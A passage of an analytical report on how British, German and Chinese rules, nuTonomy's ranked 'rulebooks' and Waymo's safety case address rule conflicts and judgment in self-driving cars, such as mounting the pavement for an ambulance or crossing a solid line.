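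The Act ties the statement to safety and provides no equivalent for legality. An "acceptably low risk" of infractions also seems to concern how often a car breaks the law, not why. Two cars might each drive onto the pavement (the sidewalk) once in 100,000 miles, one to let an ambulance through and the other because it misjudges the curb. Their risk of an infraction is the same, but only the second car has a fault that an engineer should fix.

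The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Parliament added the first aim to the original Bill, and Brian Wong, a lawyer quoted in Van Fleet World's *Self-driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026*, counted it among the main changes.

The wording allows for a higher standard, but the Department for Transport proposes that driverless cars only have to match a careful and competent driver. Some respondents to its 2025 call for evidence thought this unambitious for machines that don't get tired or drunk. In *Automated vehicles*, its 2026 consultation document, the department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that respondents listed many of the same behaviors for a higher standard as for careful and competent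 driving. It also wants to avoid adding to the UN rules, which use the same benchmark. A careful and competent driver is still better than the average one. Members of the public who discussed the phrase in six workshops often found it ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam instead.

### Ten principles without an order

The draft statement of June 2026 contains ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

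1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
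9. drive itself only within its design limits;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The next day, the transport-technology association ITS UK published a summary of its reply, *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supports the draft as a sensible foundation. MPs have since debated the safety of automated vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). The government does not appear to have published a final statement by the end of November.

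The draft presents the principles as considerations for the Secretary of State, without ranking them. Suppose an ambulance with its siren on is stuck behind a driverless car in a narrow street, and the car could let it pass by putting two wheels on an empty stretch of pavement. Principle 1 counts against this because driving on the pavement is an offence. Principle 8 seems to favour it, at least if a siren counts as an instruction. Principle 7 requires consideration for pedestrians, who might step out of a doorway. An assessor could reasonably approve a car that moves over, a car that stays put, or both.

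Another weakness of Principle 8 is that it requires the vehicle to respond "safely" to instructions from emergency services and other authorized officials, which does not necessarily mean following them. A car that stops whenever anyone in uniform raises an arm is, in a sense, responding safely, even if the officer is waving it out of the way.

Under Principle 3, the car should take "contextually appropriate" action to avoid or minimize harm. This is probably the right instruction, because a maneuver that is considerate on one street can be reckless on another. It also requires the assessor to understand the context at least as well as the car does.

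Principle 6 concerns fairness. The department explains that better overall safety should not leave any group of road users worse off, but the principle itself only requires vehicles to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. If driverless cars halved a city's pedestrian injuries from 60 a year to 30 but raised cyclists' injuries by 20%, from 10 to 12, the total would fall from 70 to 42. The explanation rules this out, while the principle may permit it. The case for permitting it is serious, since refusing would leave 30 more pedestrians injured each year to spare two cyclists. But those two cyclists would be injured for other people's benefit, and the draft gives no method for deciding when that is disproportionate.

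### Three rules a careful driver might break

The question of which rule should give way arose long before the draft. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law and recommend reforms, began studying automated vehicles in 2018. They observed that even simple-looking road rules have implicit exceptions based on common sense, personal values and prosecutors' discretion. They asked when an ADS should depart from the rules, using three examples: mounting the pavement, exceeding the speed limit and edging through pedestrians. They published an analysis of the replies in 2019. Most replies came from organizations and individuals with an interest in the subject, so the numbers indicate the disagreement among respondents but do not measure public opinion.

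The law is inconsistent on whether a driver may mount the pavement in an emergency. The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes an exception for saving life and similar emergencies, but an 1835 statute that applies in England and Wales creates a similar offence without one. Of the 124 respondents, 70 said a car should be allowed onto the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass, 64 to avoid a collision and 46 to keep traffic moving.

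Supporters mostly argued that an ADS should have the same options as a human driver. Among the practical objections, Transport Systems Catapult, a research center, expected that swerving would extremely rarely be the best course on 30 mph streets, and warned that sensors might miss someone coming out of a garden. A moral objection is that a person who runs into the road is at fault, so the car should brake and not endanger an innocent passer-by on the pavement. The commissions responded by citing a UN resolution that automated vehicles should try to tolerate other people's errors safely. This is a good answer when the pavement is clearly empty, but when the car can't reliably detect whether it is, it has to weigh a definite danger to one person against a possible danger to another.

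Some respondents wanted a human to decide when to depart from the law. London's Metropolitan Police thought the software should always obey the law and leave any departure to the "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over. This would work for a private car with a licensed driver in the front seat, but a robotaxi may have nobody aboard who can drive.

**Exceeding the speed limit.** Police guidelines suggest a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The commissions asked whether an ADS might use that margin, and the 123 respondents split about evenly. The engineering firm Amey described a car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry appears ahead in the overtaking lane. The car may need to speed up to get back in. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety replied that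 an ADS should avoid getting into such positions, and that the margin exists because speed-measuring equipment is imprecise and police concentrate on serious offenders.

Transport Systems Catapult predicted that manufacturers would compete to use any tolerance above the speed limit until it became the new limit. This seems likely, and the added danger would not be trivial, since a car at 35 mph has 36% more kinetic energy than at 30. But in a poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organization, 85% would let automated vehicles speed in the interests of safety and 68% to maintain traffic flow, though pedestrians might have answered differently.

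The commissions asked whether a car might ever edge toward people in its path, at some risk of injuring anyone who didn't move. About 60 of 125 respondents were strongly against it, and about 30 argued in favor, mostly with conditions. Charles Fox, who uses game theory to study interactions between pedestrians and automated vehicles, made the most developed argument for it. He argued that if a car always yields, pedestrians will learn to take priority every time, and the car will never get anywhere. It therefore needs a credible threat of some penalty for people who won't move, though it would rarely carry out the threat.

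The first half of this argument is plausible, and trials have produced many examples of people stepping in front of automated vehicles. But it doesn't follow that deterring them requires injury. Fox's own wording allows for other unpleasant consequences, and respondents suggested warnings and even a spray of water. Most people also have little reason to hold up cars. The consultancy Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished creeping forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately allowing contact, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. Whether even gentle creeping is acceptable depends on context. The commissions gave the example of a group standing around a casualty in the road, where a human driver would see at once that pushing through was wrong.

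### What became of the questions

The commissions concluded that nobody could write a "digital highway code" with a precise rule for every situation. They suggested a forum where regulators and developers would discuss how road rules apply to automated vehicles and explain to the public how they resolve conflicts, such as when a car may cross a white line or mount the pavement. A third consultation, *A regulatory framework for automated vehicles*, followed in December 2020 and concentrated on authorization, safety in use and the definition of self-driving. *Automated vehicles*, the commissions' final report of January 2022, included the forum as Recommendation 31, which the Department for Transport (2022) reprinted in its own policy paper.

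The 2026 consultation document doesn't mention a forum. The draft principles cover pavements and edging only through general words such as "considerate". They are clearer on speed, because under Principle 1 a vehicle should comply with speed limits. Taken literally, the same principle would keep every car off the pavement, even when an ambulance needs to pass.

Principle 10 may reinforce this literal reading. Under it, any data developers use about human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and attentive and who "follow traffic rules". This condition sensibly excludes habitual speeders, but if a developer applies it strictly, it also excludes the driver who mounts the curb to let an ambulance pass, losing some of the best evidence of how careful people handle a rule conflict.

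### Why the draft contains no number

Some people wanted a numerical standard, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safest few percent of them. The department rejected this for three main reasons.

The first is the amount of data required. As with California's test miles, showing a rate no higher than one injury crash per million miles (a made-up benchmark) would take about three million miles without an injury crash. A pilot of 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need just over four years to cover that distance, and one unlucky crash would mean driving even more miles.

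Choosing a benchmark is also difficult. Risk varies between types of road, one locality may have too few crashes to give a reliable rate, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Finally, crash figures arrive too late, because an authority has to decide before the cars are in general use, when most of the crashes that would settle the question haven't happened.

These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the entry requirement, but weaker reasons to go without a crash-rate target later, when thousands of cars may be on the road and the Secretary of State has to report on their performance every year. A published target would at least let outsiders check the government's conclusion. It would add little information about the cars' judgment, though, because many errors of judgment cause no crash.

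The department relies on behavior rather than outcomes. It reasons that if a vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers and the roads will become safer overall. The strength of this inference depends on which behavior the assessors see.

### Borrowing the examiner's framework

The VCA has worked with the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, on a set of behavioral competencies for automated vehicles. They applied the assessment framework for driving examiners to the way an ADS drives. The agencies will use the result first for pilot schemes, and the department expects it to support full authorization later.

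In a pilot application, the competencies are a supporting part of a larger assessment modeled on UN Regulation No. 185. The assessment includes spot tests on roads, tracks and in simulation to check the company's evidence. Remote staff may only advise the vehicle, and the operator must plan how first responders can stop or move it in an emergency.

The consultation document doesn't list the competencies. DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025), which describes the test for prospective examiners, gives an idea of what they may be. The drive lasts about 45 minutes and covers 12 competencies. Most concern skill, including use of the controls, mirrors, signals, bends, junctions, following distance and reversing. Others involve some judgment, since candidates should approach hazards "without being over cautious", make reasonable progress, and take particular care over the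 more vulnerable road users. None of the 12 mentions a person directing traffic or a conflict between rules.

A trained examiner can assess things that the UN's cut-in formula can't, such as whether a car waits at a junction long after a sensible driver would have gone. But examiners are less consistent than a formula, because one might be more forgiving than another. The agencies could measure how much examiners differ by having several of them score the same recorded drives separately and publishing how often they agree.

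The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach to automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the examiner training program of the CBR, the Dutch driving-test organization. Its assessors would compare the system's driving with various categories drawn from standards for human drivers. This benchmark is higher than an ordinary license and much more definite than "careful and competent" alone, since the CBR already decides which applicants meet it. But it defines proficiency at driving, and lane keeping on a motorway gives an examiner few chances to see whether a system follows instructions from the right people.

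### The part where the candidate explains

For about five minutes of the British drive, would-be examiners describe aloud what they see, how they are prioritizing risks and what they plan to do. The assessor can then tell whether a candidate slowed down because a child was near the curb or just happened to slow down at the right moment.

An ADS offers no such help unless its developer has built some in. Even then, a fluent commentary may not reflect what determined the driving, so the developer would have to show that it does. The draft principles don't require this. The department considered a principle on explainability and decided that other parts of the regulatory system could deal with it better. It made the same decision about cybersecurity and named the document that sets out its approach, but it named no such document for explainability.

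Leaving out the reasons for a car's actions is defensible if the principles are only about how a vehicle behaves, since a car that drives well without explaining itself is safer than one that explains itself but drives badly. But the omission makes judgment harder to assess, because the reason for an action is often the best clue to what the car will do next time. In the Law Commissions' 2018 consultation, 71 of 115 respondents wanted developers to publish their ethics policies. Richard Morris of the innovation agency Innovate UK, replying in a personal capacity, proposed a more practical measure in which developers would document how they expected the system to behave in ethically difficult situations, in enough detail for an accident investigator to determine whether a car had done what its developer intended. This would require no insight into the software's reasoning, and an authority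 could demand the documentation before approval.

### What a short driving test takes for granted

An ordinary learner takes a shorter test than a would-be examiner. According to DVSA's *Car driving test*, the learner's test lasts 38 to 40 minutes, including at least 30 minutes of driving. At an average of 20 mph, a learner covers 10 miles in 30 minutes, so a situation that arises once in 100,000 miles would come up in one test in 10,000. Nearly everyone who passes can therefore drive for decades without an examiner having seen them deal with a casualty in the road or a police officer waving them through a red light.

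This is tolerable because the examiner can assume that candidates bring an understanding they gained outside driving. By the age of 17, a candidate knows what a uniform means, why people make way for ambulances and why a crowd might gather around someone on the ground. The test only has to establish that the candidate can control a car and apply the rules of the road, so the examiner never checks this understanding. An ADS hasn't had a human upbringing, so if it drives the same 10 miles equally well, the examiner learns as much about its skill but much less about what it would do in situations that didn't come up.

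The license doesn't rest on upbringing alone. Learners also take a theory test, and once they pass, they risk injury and can lose their licenses if they drive badly. Plenty of young drivers show poor judgment anyway. These facts don't help the case for the ADS much, because fear of injury affects a driver at the moment of decision, while the threat of losing an authorization affects a company's managers, usually after something has gone wrong.

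A better objection is that training may give an ADS some of what an upbringing gives a human driver. Developers can train systems on enormous amounts of recorded driving, and an AI model that has also learned from text and pictures may well recognize a casualty and a worried crowd. This could be enough, but confidence in human candidates comes from long experience of how people behave after passing the test, and a new system has no such record. It could build one in service, though a major software update might make part of it out of date.

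Nobody in Britain proposes to authorize a car on the strength of a half-hour drive. The argument counts against relying on the drive alone, and it strengthens the case for staged tests like those California could run with a person in a vest. British examiners could also stage the crowd around a casualty and the ambulance behind, which they never need to do when testing a teenage learner. The pilot scheme's spot tests could include this, but they are meant to check evidence the applicant has already submitted. A developer that has never thought about the crowd will have submitted no evidence about it.

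## Rules that conflict: German law, a Chinese compliance test and ranked rules

Under German law, a driverless car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must stop, and a human then decides whether it may go on. Chinese researchers have developed a test that checks obedience to traffic rules against 398 criteria. Engineers at the self-driving car developer nuTonomy ranked the rules in advance so that the software can work out which one to break when rules conflict.

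### Stop first, then ask

The German instruction is in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, added in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), lists what the car's equipment must be able to do. The equipment must drive the car without constant supervision and comply with the traffic rules addressed to drivers. If the car could continue only by breaking those rules, the equipment must put it into a minimal risk condition. It must then propose possible maneuvers to a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car, and send that person enough data to judge the situation.

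The parliamentary transport committee changed the supervisor's role before the bill passed. The government's draft required the supervisor to release a proposed maneuver as soon as the car signaled it and the data allowed an assessment, which left little room for judgment. The committee's report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), added that the supervisor must evaluate the maneuver and release it only if it doesn't endanger traffic safety. The committee also defined the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.

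Suppose the car meets the broken-down van, with a solid line beside it and nobody in authority nearby. The car stops, switches on its hazard lights and proposes crossing the line. The supervisor looks at the data and decides whether the car may depart from the rule. Even if the supervisor approves, the software must check the maneuver again and not carry it out if it would endanger anyone, for example because a cyclist has appeared in the meantime.

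It is less clear whether the supervisor's approval makes the maneuver lawful. The car has stopped because it could continue only by breaking traffic law, so unless the situation changes, any maneuver it proposes will break a rule. The government's notes to the bill call these "exceptional" maneuvers that the situation requires. But the condition the supervisor has to check is safety, and the provisions on releasing a maneuver don't explicitly lift the ban on crossing the line. A cautious supervisor might therefore leave the car where it is. The vehicle's registered keeper must take out liability insurance for the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021), which helps with claims for damage but doesn't settle whether the crossing was legal.

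The procedure also depends on supervisors being available. If the radio link fails, as it would in a dead zone, a car behind a van cannot contact a supervisor and must enter a minimal risk condition. If a blackout stops hundreds of cars at once, as one did in San Francisco, the supervisors would have to work through them one by one.

### When the car need not ask

Some apparent conflicts never reach the supervisor, because German traffic law has already ranked the rules. Section 36 of the traffic code puts police officers' signals above all other rules and signs, so a car that crosses a solid line because an officer waves it across breaks no law and has no reason to stop. The same section leaves the driver's duty of care in place, so the car must still wait for a cyclist whom the officer hasn't noticed. The ranking resolves this conflict well, provided that the car can tell a police officer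 from a van driver in a safety vest.

In an emergency, such as a child running into the road, the car has to brake or swerve at once, without waiting for a supervisor. The detailed requirements are in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). It lists the reasons a car may leave its lane, including avoiding a collision, getting around an obstacle and making way for emergency vehicles. The list doesn't mention solid lines, but the ordinance comes closer than the UN and EU regulations to permitting a car to cross one to avoid a crash.

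In the same list, getting around an obstacle is an accepted reason for leaving the lane, but section 1e requires the car to stop if going on would break traffic law, so it is unclear whether the car may pass the van by itself. The most natural reading is that it may do so where the line is broken, but needs the supervisor where the line is solid.

### The person who decides

Supervisors need a degree or technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They also need training from the manufacturer, a driver's license and a reasonably clean record. They may delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in the vehicle or transport sector. These people train with the manufacturer every year and take a practical exam that includes simulated malfunctions.

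These requirements suit a job that is mostly diagnosing faults. They are less suited to deciding whether a car should break a traffic rule, since an aerospace degree doesn't make someone better at judging how much room to give a cyclist. The exam could easily test that decision too. Trainees could watch twenty recorded cases of blocked lanes and explain their decision in each, and the examiner could check whether they treat similar cases alike.

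A safeguard in the ordinance may also slow the supervisor down. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. But if the stationary car endangers the safety or smooth flow of traffic, somebody must remove it from the road immediately, and the investigation can follow. This exception probably covers a car behind a van on a busy street. The rules don't define "immediately" in minutes, so a court or an authority may eventually have to decide how much delay is allowed.

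German law requires the keeper to store data whenever a supervisor intervenes, including how often and when supervisors released maneuvers, and to hand the data over if the authorities need them for their work. A rule conflict can therefore leave a record even if nobody crashes and no police officer sees it. If the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) collected these records, it could find out which road rules most often stop driverless cars, and whether different operators' supervisors decide the same cases differently.

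### Harm that the car can't avoid

Section 1e also requires the car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every available action would harm some legally protected interest, the system must take the importance of each interest into account. As in the EU regulation, human life ranks highest, and the system may not weight people's lives by personal characteristics.

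These provisions go back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the federal transport minister, which published 20 rules in June 2017. The commission put human life above animals and property. It prohibited any distinction between possible victims by features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also thought that true dilemmas, in which a decision means choosing one life over another, depend too much on the actual situation to be standardized in advance.

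Parliament left out the commission's more difficult points, including its position on the number of victims. The commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Section 1e includes neither point. If a car can't stop and must endanger either one pedestrian or three, the statute forbids it to consider their ages but doesn't specify whether it may count them. The developer has to decide, or leave the outcome to whatever the software happens to do.

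The commission also said that the people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who have no part in them. The ordinance contains only a weaker rule, also found in the EU regulation, that a car may not protect other people's lives less than its passengers' lives. Equal protection would satisfy that rule, but one could argue that a pedestrian deserves more, because the passenger chose to take the ride and the pedestrian had no say in it.

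Engineers can test whether a car obeys the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. The ban doesn't require the car to ignore those characteristics, since a car that recognizes a child can sensibly slow down because children are more likely to run into the road. In a simulation of an unavoidable collision, a tester could replace a figure of an older adult with one of a younger adult, keep its size, position and movement the same, and see whether the car's path changes. If it does, the developer would need to explain why. This kind of test can't establish whether a car should take the number of people at risk into account.

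### What the KBA examines

The KBA grants a vehicle's operating permit. It chooses test scenarios from a catalog that the manufacturer supplies, and the tests must include driving in real traffic. Testers must also check every relevant requirement in the ordinance, at least in simulation. The ordinance requires cars to recognize officers' signals and take them into account, so testers must check this before approval. The EU regulation does not clearly require this test.

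The numerical pass criteria mostly concern collisions and distances. The cut-in values match those in the EU regulation. The German limits are stricter for people crossing: the car must avoid pedestrians moving at up to 7 km/h and cyclists at up to 25 km/h, compared with 5 and 15 km/h in the EU rules. When others have priority, the car must stay more than three seconds from a collision with them. In the first blocked-lane example, this would rule out the 2.7-second margin, and the car could set off only if the oncoming cyclist was more than about 93 meters away instead of 90. There is no comparable number for how the car should respond to an officer or which cases it should refer to the supervisor.

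So far Germany has little experience of these rules in regular service. According to *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026), a commercial robotaxi service needs an operating permit for the vehicle, approval of its operating area, registration and a passenger transport license, and most German projects are still trials or pilots. Elsewhere, in countries such as the United States and China, more than 8,000 robotaxis operate commercially in over 20 cities. Waymo announced in September 2026 that it would begin test drives in Munich, where it aims to offer a commercial service toward the end of 2027.

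Trial permits are not evidence that section 1e works. *Momenta erhält deutschlandweite Zulassung für Testfahrten der Stufe 4* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the KBA gave the Chinese company Momenta a nationwide permit for Level 4 test drives in cities. But the ordinance requires a technical supervisor to be on site during such tests, and it lets the KBA exempt test vehicles from section 1e altogether. A trial may therefore never include an empty car sending its proposal to a remote office and waiting for a reply.

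Methods for testing the cars in real traffic are also new. *Meilenstein autonomer Mobilität* (2026) reports that inspectors first tried one in June 2026, when the Technical University of Munich's research vehicle EDGAR drove through Berlin. The technology could be in use from 2028, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* (2026).

### A test with 398 criteria

The Research Institute of Road Safety, which belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security, presented the Chinese compliance test to the UN's working group on automated vehicles in September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the test starts from the principle that an automated driving system should obey the same traffic rules as a human driver in the country where it operates. The researchers had found that systems under test followed those rules inconsistently.

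They divided driving into 12 core tasks, grouped under safety, operation and interaction, and wrote 398 criteria for judging whether a vehicle complies. Testers use simulation to repeat a dangerous situation many times, closed sites to stage it with a real vehicle, and public roads to encounter situations that nobody planned. China was already using the results to evaluate vehicles in its Level 3 pilot project, and expected them to inform future standards.

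The Chinese compliance test is far more detailed than a general requirement to obey traffic law. It also comes from the ministry in charge of China's traffic police, so the same organization wrote the test and enforces the rules. That narrows the usual gap between vehicle law and traffic law.

The published summary and session record mention no criteria for exceptions or for conflicts between rules. Some of the 398 criteria may cover them, for instance by allowing a car to cross a solid line when an officer directs it to. But passing a separate test for each rule would not establish how a car behaves when two rules conflict. If no test combined an ambulance with a solid line, a car could pass every lane-keeping test and every ambulance test without showing whether it would cross the line to make way. The 398 criteria form 79,003 possible pairs. Most of these never conflict, so testers would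 need far fewer scenarios, but somebody would have to find the pairs that do.

Testers would also need to decide how to score a justified violation. Suppose a car crosses a solid line to avoid hitting a child. If one criterion is "does not cross a solid line", the car fails it for making the safer choice. The testers could add an exception for avoiding a collision, but they would then be deciding part of the ranking of rules themselves.

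### How a rulebook works

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that nuTonomy used in its cars, in which the ranking can also be explicit. A "rulebook" is a set of rules, some or all of which are ranked by priority. Each rule gives every possible path a violation score, which is zero if the path complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed up in an emergency will do so as briefly as it can.

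The rulebook then compares the paths as follows:

Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

Doing worse on one rule is acceptable only if the path does better on a more important one. Path x is strictly better than path y if x is at least as good as y but y isn't at least as good as x. When the rules are in a complete order, the software compares the paths on the top rule first and goes to the next rule only if they tie.

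Return to the broken-down van. The cyclist has gone by, the far lane is empty, and the car has three options. It can wait, pass the van closely, or pass it with more room. Three rules apply, and the scores are made up:

- Blockage is 1 if the car stays stuck behind the van and 0 if it gets past.
- Line is how far the car goes over the solid line, in meters.
- Clearance is how far the car falls short of leaving one meter beside the van.

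| Path | Blockage | Line | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Close pass | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wide pass | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose the rules are ranked with blockage first, then clearance, then the line. Waiting comes last because it scores 1 on blockage, while both passes score 0. Clearance then decides between the passes, and the wide pass wins because it scores 0 and the other scores 0.5. The wide pass goes further over the line, but the line rule ranks below clearance.

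If the line rule and the clearance rule swap places, the close pass wins, because 0.4 is less than 0.9. If the line rule is ranked first, the car waits, because waiting is the only path that scores 0 on that rule. This last order resembles what German law requires of a car acting alone, before the supervisor gets involved. All three cases have the same road, car and scores, and differ only in the ranking.

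nuTonomy's researchers obtained the same kind of result with their planning software. In an experiment with a stationary vehicle in the lane, ranking clearance above lane keeping produced a path that crossed the lane boundary. With the opposite ranking, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

### Leaving two rules unranked

Now suppose that blockage ranks above the other two rules, but nobody has ranked line and clearance against each other. Both passes are still better than waiting. The close pass does worse on clearance and the wide pass does worse on the line, and neither has an advantage on a higher-ranked rule to make up for it. Neither pass is at least as good as the other, so the rulebook leaves the choice to the developer.

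Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful because a specification shouldn't settle details that its writers don't care about. That seems right for a few centimeters of clearance. But on more serious matters, if two rules are unranked, two manufacturers could build cars that behave in opposite ways and both comply. Britain's ten draft principles are also unranked, which leaves assessors in much the same position. If all three rules here were unranked, the rulebook couldn't determine whether the car should wait or go.

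Giving two rules the same rank is different from leaving them unranked, because the developer may then combine them into a single score. Suppose the combined score is the line violation plus k times the clearance violation:

- Close pass: 0.4 + 0.5k
- Wide pass: 0.9

The car takes the wide pass if k is greater than 1, meaning that a meter of missing clearance counts for more than a meter over the line. An auditor who reads only that the rules have "equal priority" would not know that the car's choice depends on k.

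One problem with strict rankings is that even a tiny violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one, however large. For example, a new top rule could measure how far the car falls short of a three-second margin to oncoming traffic. If passing would leave a margin of 2.7 seconds to an oncoming cyclist, passing scores 0.3 and waiting scores 0, so the car waits. Once the cyclist has gone by, every path scores 0 and the lower rules let the car cross. But the car would also wait at a margin of 2.99 seconds, even with an ambulance stuck behind it. A developer can soften this by lowering the threshold or giving rules equal rank, but either change requires another number that somebody has to justify.

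### Following a ranking and choosing one

Once a ranking and its scores are public, an examiner can test whether a car follows them. The examiner stages a blocked lane, records the car's path, scores that path and the available alternatives, and checks whether any alternative was better. If the car took the close pass when the ranking favored the wide one, it failed. Running the case in simulation with perfect data about the surroundings would show whether the fault lies in perception or in the decision.

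An examiner could apply this test without access to the car's software, because a rulebook ranks outcomes that an observer can measure. It would work even on an end-to-end system, which contains no list of rules, and it improves on asking whether a car behaved "considerately".

The test can't establish that the ranking is right, as another of nuTonomy's experiments illustrates. The researchers made two vehicles suddenly appear in the planner's data about 12 meters ahead of the car, which was traveling at 9.5 meters per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². It needed 12.9 meters to stop, and the vehicles were moving toward it, so it couldn't avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to slow down and would hit the other vehicle less hard. When the rulebook made it more important to avoid collisions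 that would be the car's own fault than to avoid other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side of the road.

Each path was correct under its own ranking. Under the second ranking, the car takes a harder impact to avoid being at fault. One argument for this is that the people in the oncoming lane have done nothing wrong, and swerving would bring the crash to them. But it is hard to reconcile with a duty to reduce harm, such as the one in German law. A perfect score in a compliance test would not settle the disagreement.

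Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should fix the most important rules and priorities, especially those on safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then fill in the rest. The researchers prove that a manufacturer can rank previously unranked rules, combine rules of equal rank in suitable ways, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any strict preference between paths that the original rulebook established. This guarantee doesn't extend to inserting a new rule higher up. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and check that each manufacturer's longer version respects it.

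The debate would be large but manageable. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen groups. A dozen groups make 66 pairs, few enough to discuss one at a time. Some answers would probably surprise the experts, and others might be inconsistent with each other. If the public ranked safety margins above lane rules, lane rules above traffic flow, and traffic flow above safety margins, no order could satisfy all three preferences. Somebody would still have to choose the final order, and a legislature has a better claim to do so than a company's planning team.

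### Turning traffic law into code

A rulebook for a driverless car needs rules that a computer can apply, but legislators write traffic codes for people. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) proposes a separate software adviser that holds a formal version of Britain's road rules. Given a description of the situation, it lists the actions that the rules call for and labels each one "must" or "should". The labels keep the Highway Code's distinction between legal duties and recommendations. They give a developer a reason to put a "must" before a "should", but they don't help when two duties conflict.

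*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) focuses on the assumptions developers make when they turn law into requirements. It represents the expected behavior in a structured vocabulary of situations, actions and norms, links each requirement to the need behind it, and applies this approach to two scenarios under German law. An auditor could use such links to find out whether a car never crosses a solid line because of the traffic code or only because a developer preferred it.

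Those assumptions can matter more than the legal text. Under German law a driver must normally keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. As a formula, this becomes

d = v × t + v² / (2a) − v² / (2b)

where d is the minimum distance, v is the speed of both vehicles, t is the delay before the car brakes, a is the car's own braking and b is the braking of the vehicle ahead. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and both vehicles braking at 6 m/s², the required distance is 1.4 meters. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the maximum that the German ordinance tells developers to assume for other vehicles, the distance rises to 7.8 meters. (The calculation leaves out the time that brakes take to reach full force.) Both versions are faithful to the words of the law, but one would have the car driving almost on another vehicle's bumper.

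Formal rules also need updating when legislatures amend traffic codes. In Germany, any change to an approved vehicle needs the KBA's permission before use, so an amendment to the traffic code could require both new software and a new approval. If the government published and updated a formal code, manufacturers would not each have to translate the same law, and outsiders could challenge disputed choices, such as the value of b.

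A language model could help translate each provision into a formal draft before approval, and lawyers could check the draft against cases in which courts have already decided who was at fault. Examiners would then have a fixed set of rules to test. A model that interpreted the law during the drive could also be applied to situations for which nobody wrote a formal rule. But it would be harder to approve, because a small change in the description of the scene might change its answer. Its response time would also matter, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 meters per second.

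Speed matters much less once the car has stopped behind the van. A model could then show the technical supervisor the relevant provisions, with the reasons for and against crossing, but a busy supervisor may accept whatever the model recommends. An authority could measure this by mixing in cases where the recommendation is wrong, such as one in which a cyclist is visible in the video but missing from the model's summary, and counting how many supervisors release the maneuver anyway.

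## Waymo's safety case and crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published more than any other developer about how it decides that its cars are ready for the road. When it released its approval criteria in June 2025, it said that no company of its kind had shared that much detail before (Waymo, 2025). It also publishes crash figures for more than 270 million driverless miles. Those figures are now so good that one could ask why the cars' judgment should be examined separately.

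### How a safety case fits together

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products from the American standards organization UL, requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use in a given environment. A case for robotaxis in San Francisco therefore doesn't cover trucks on a Texas freeway. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard gives developers a minimum set of topics to consider but lets them choose how to build the argument. The topics include charging, towing and maintenance as well as driving. Several parts of the standard suggest stating the argument's limitations.

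UL 4600 defines "acceptable" relative to the overall risk set in the safety case itself, so a developer could cover every topic honestly and still choose a safety margin that cyclists would find too small.

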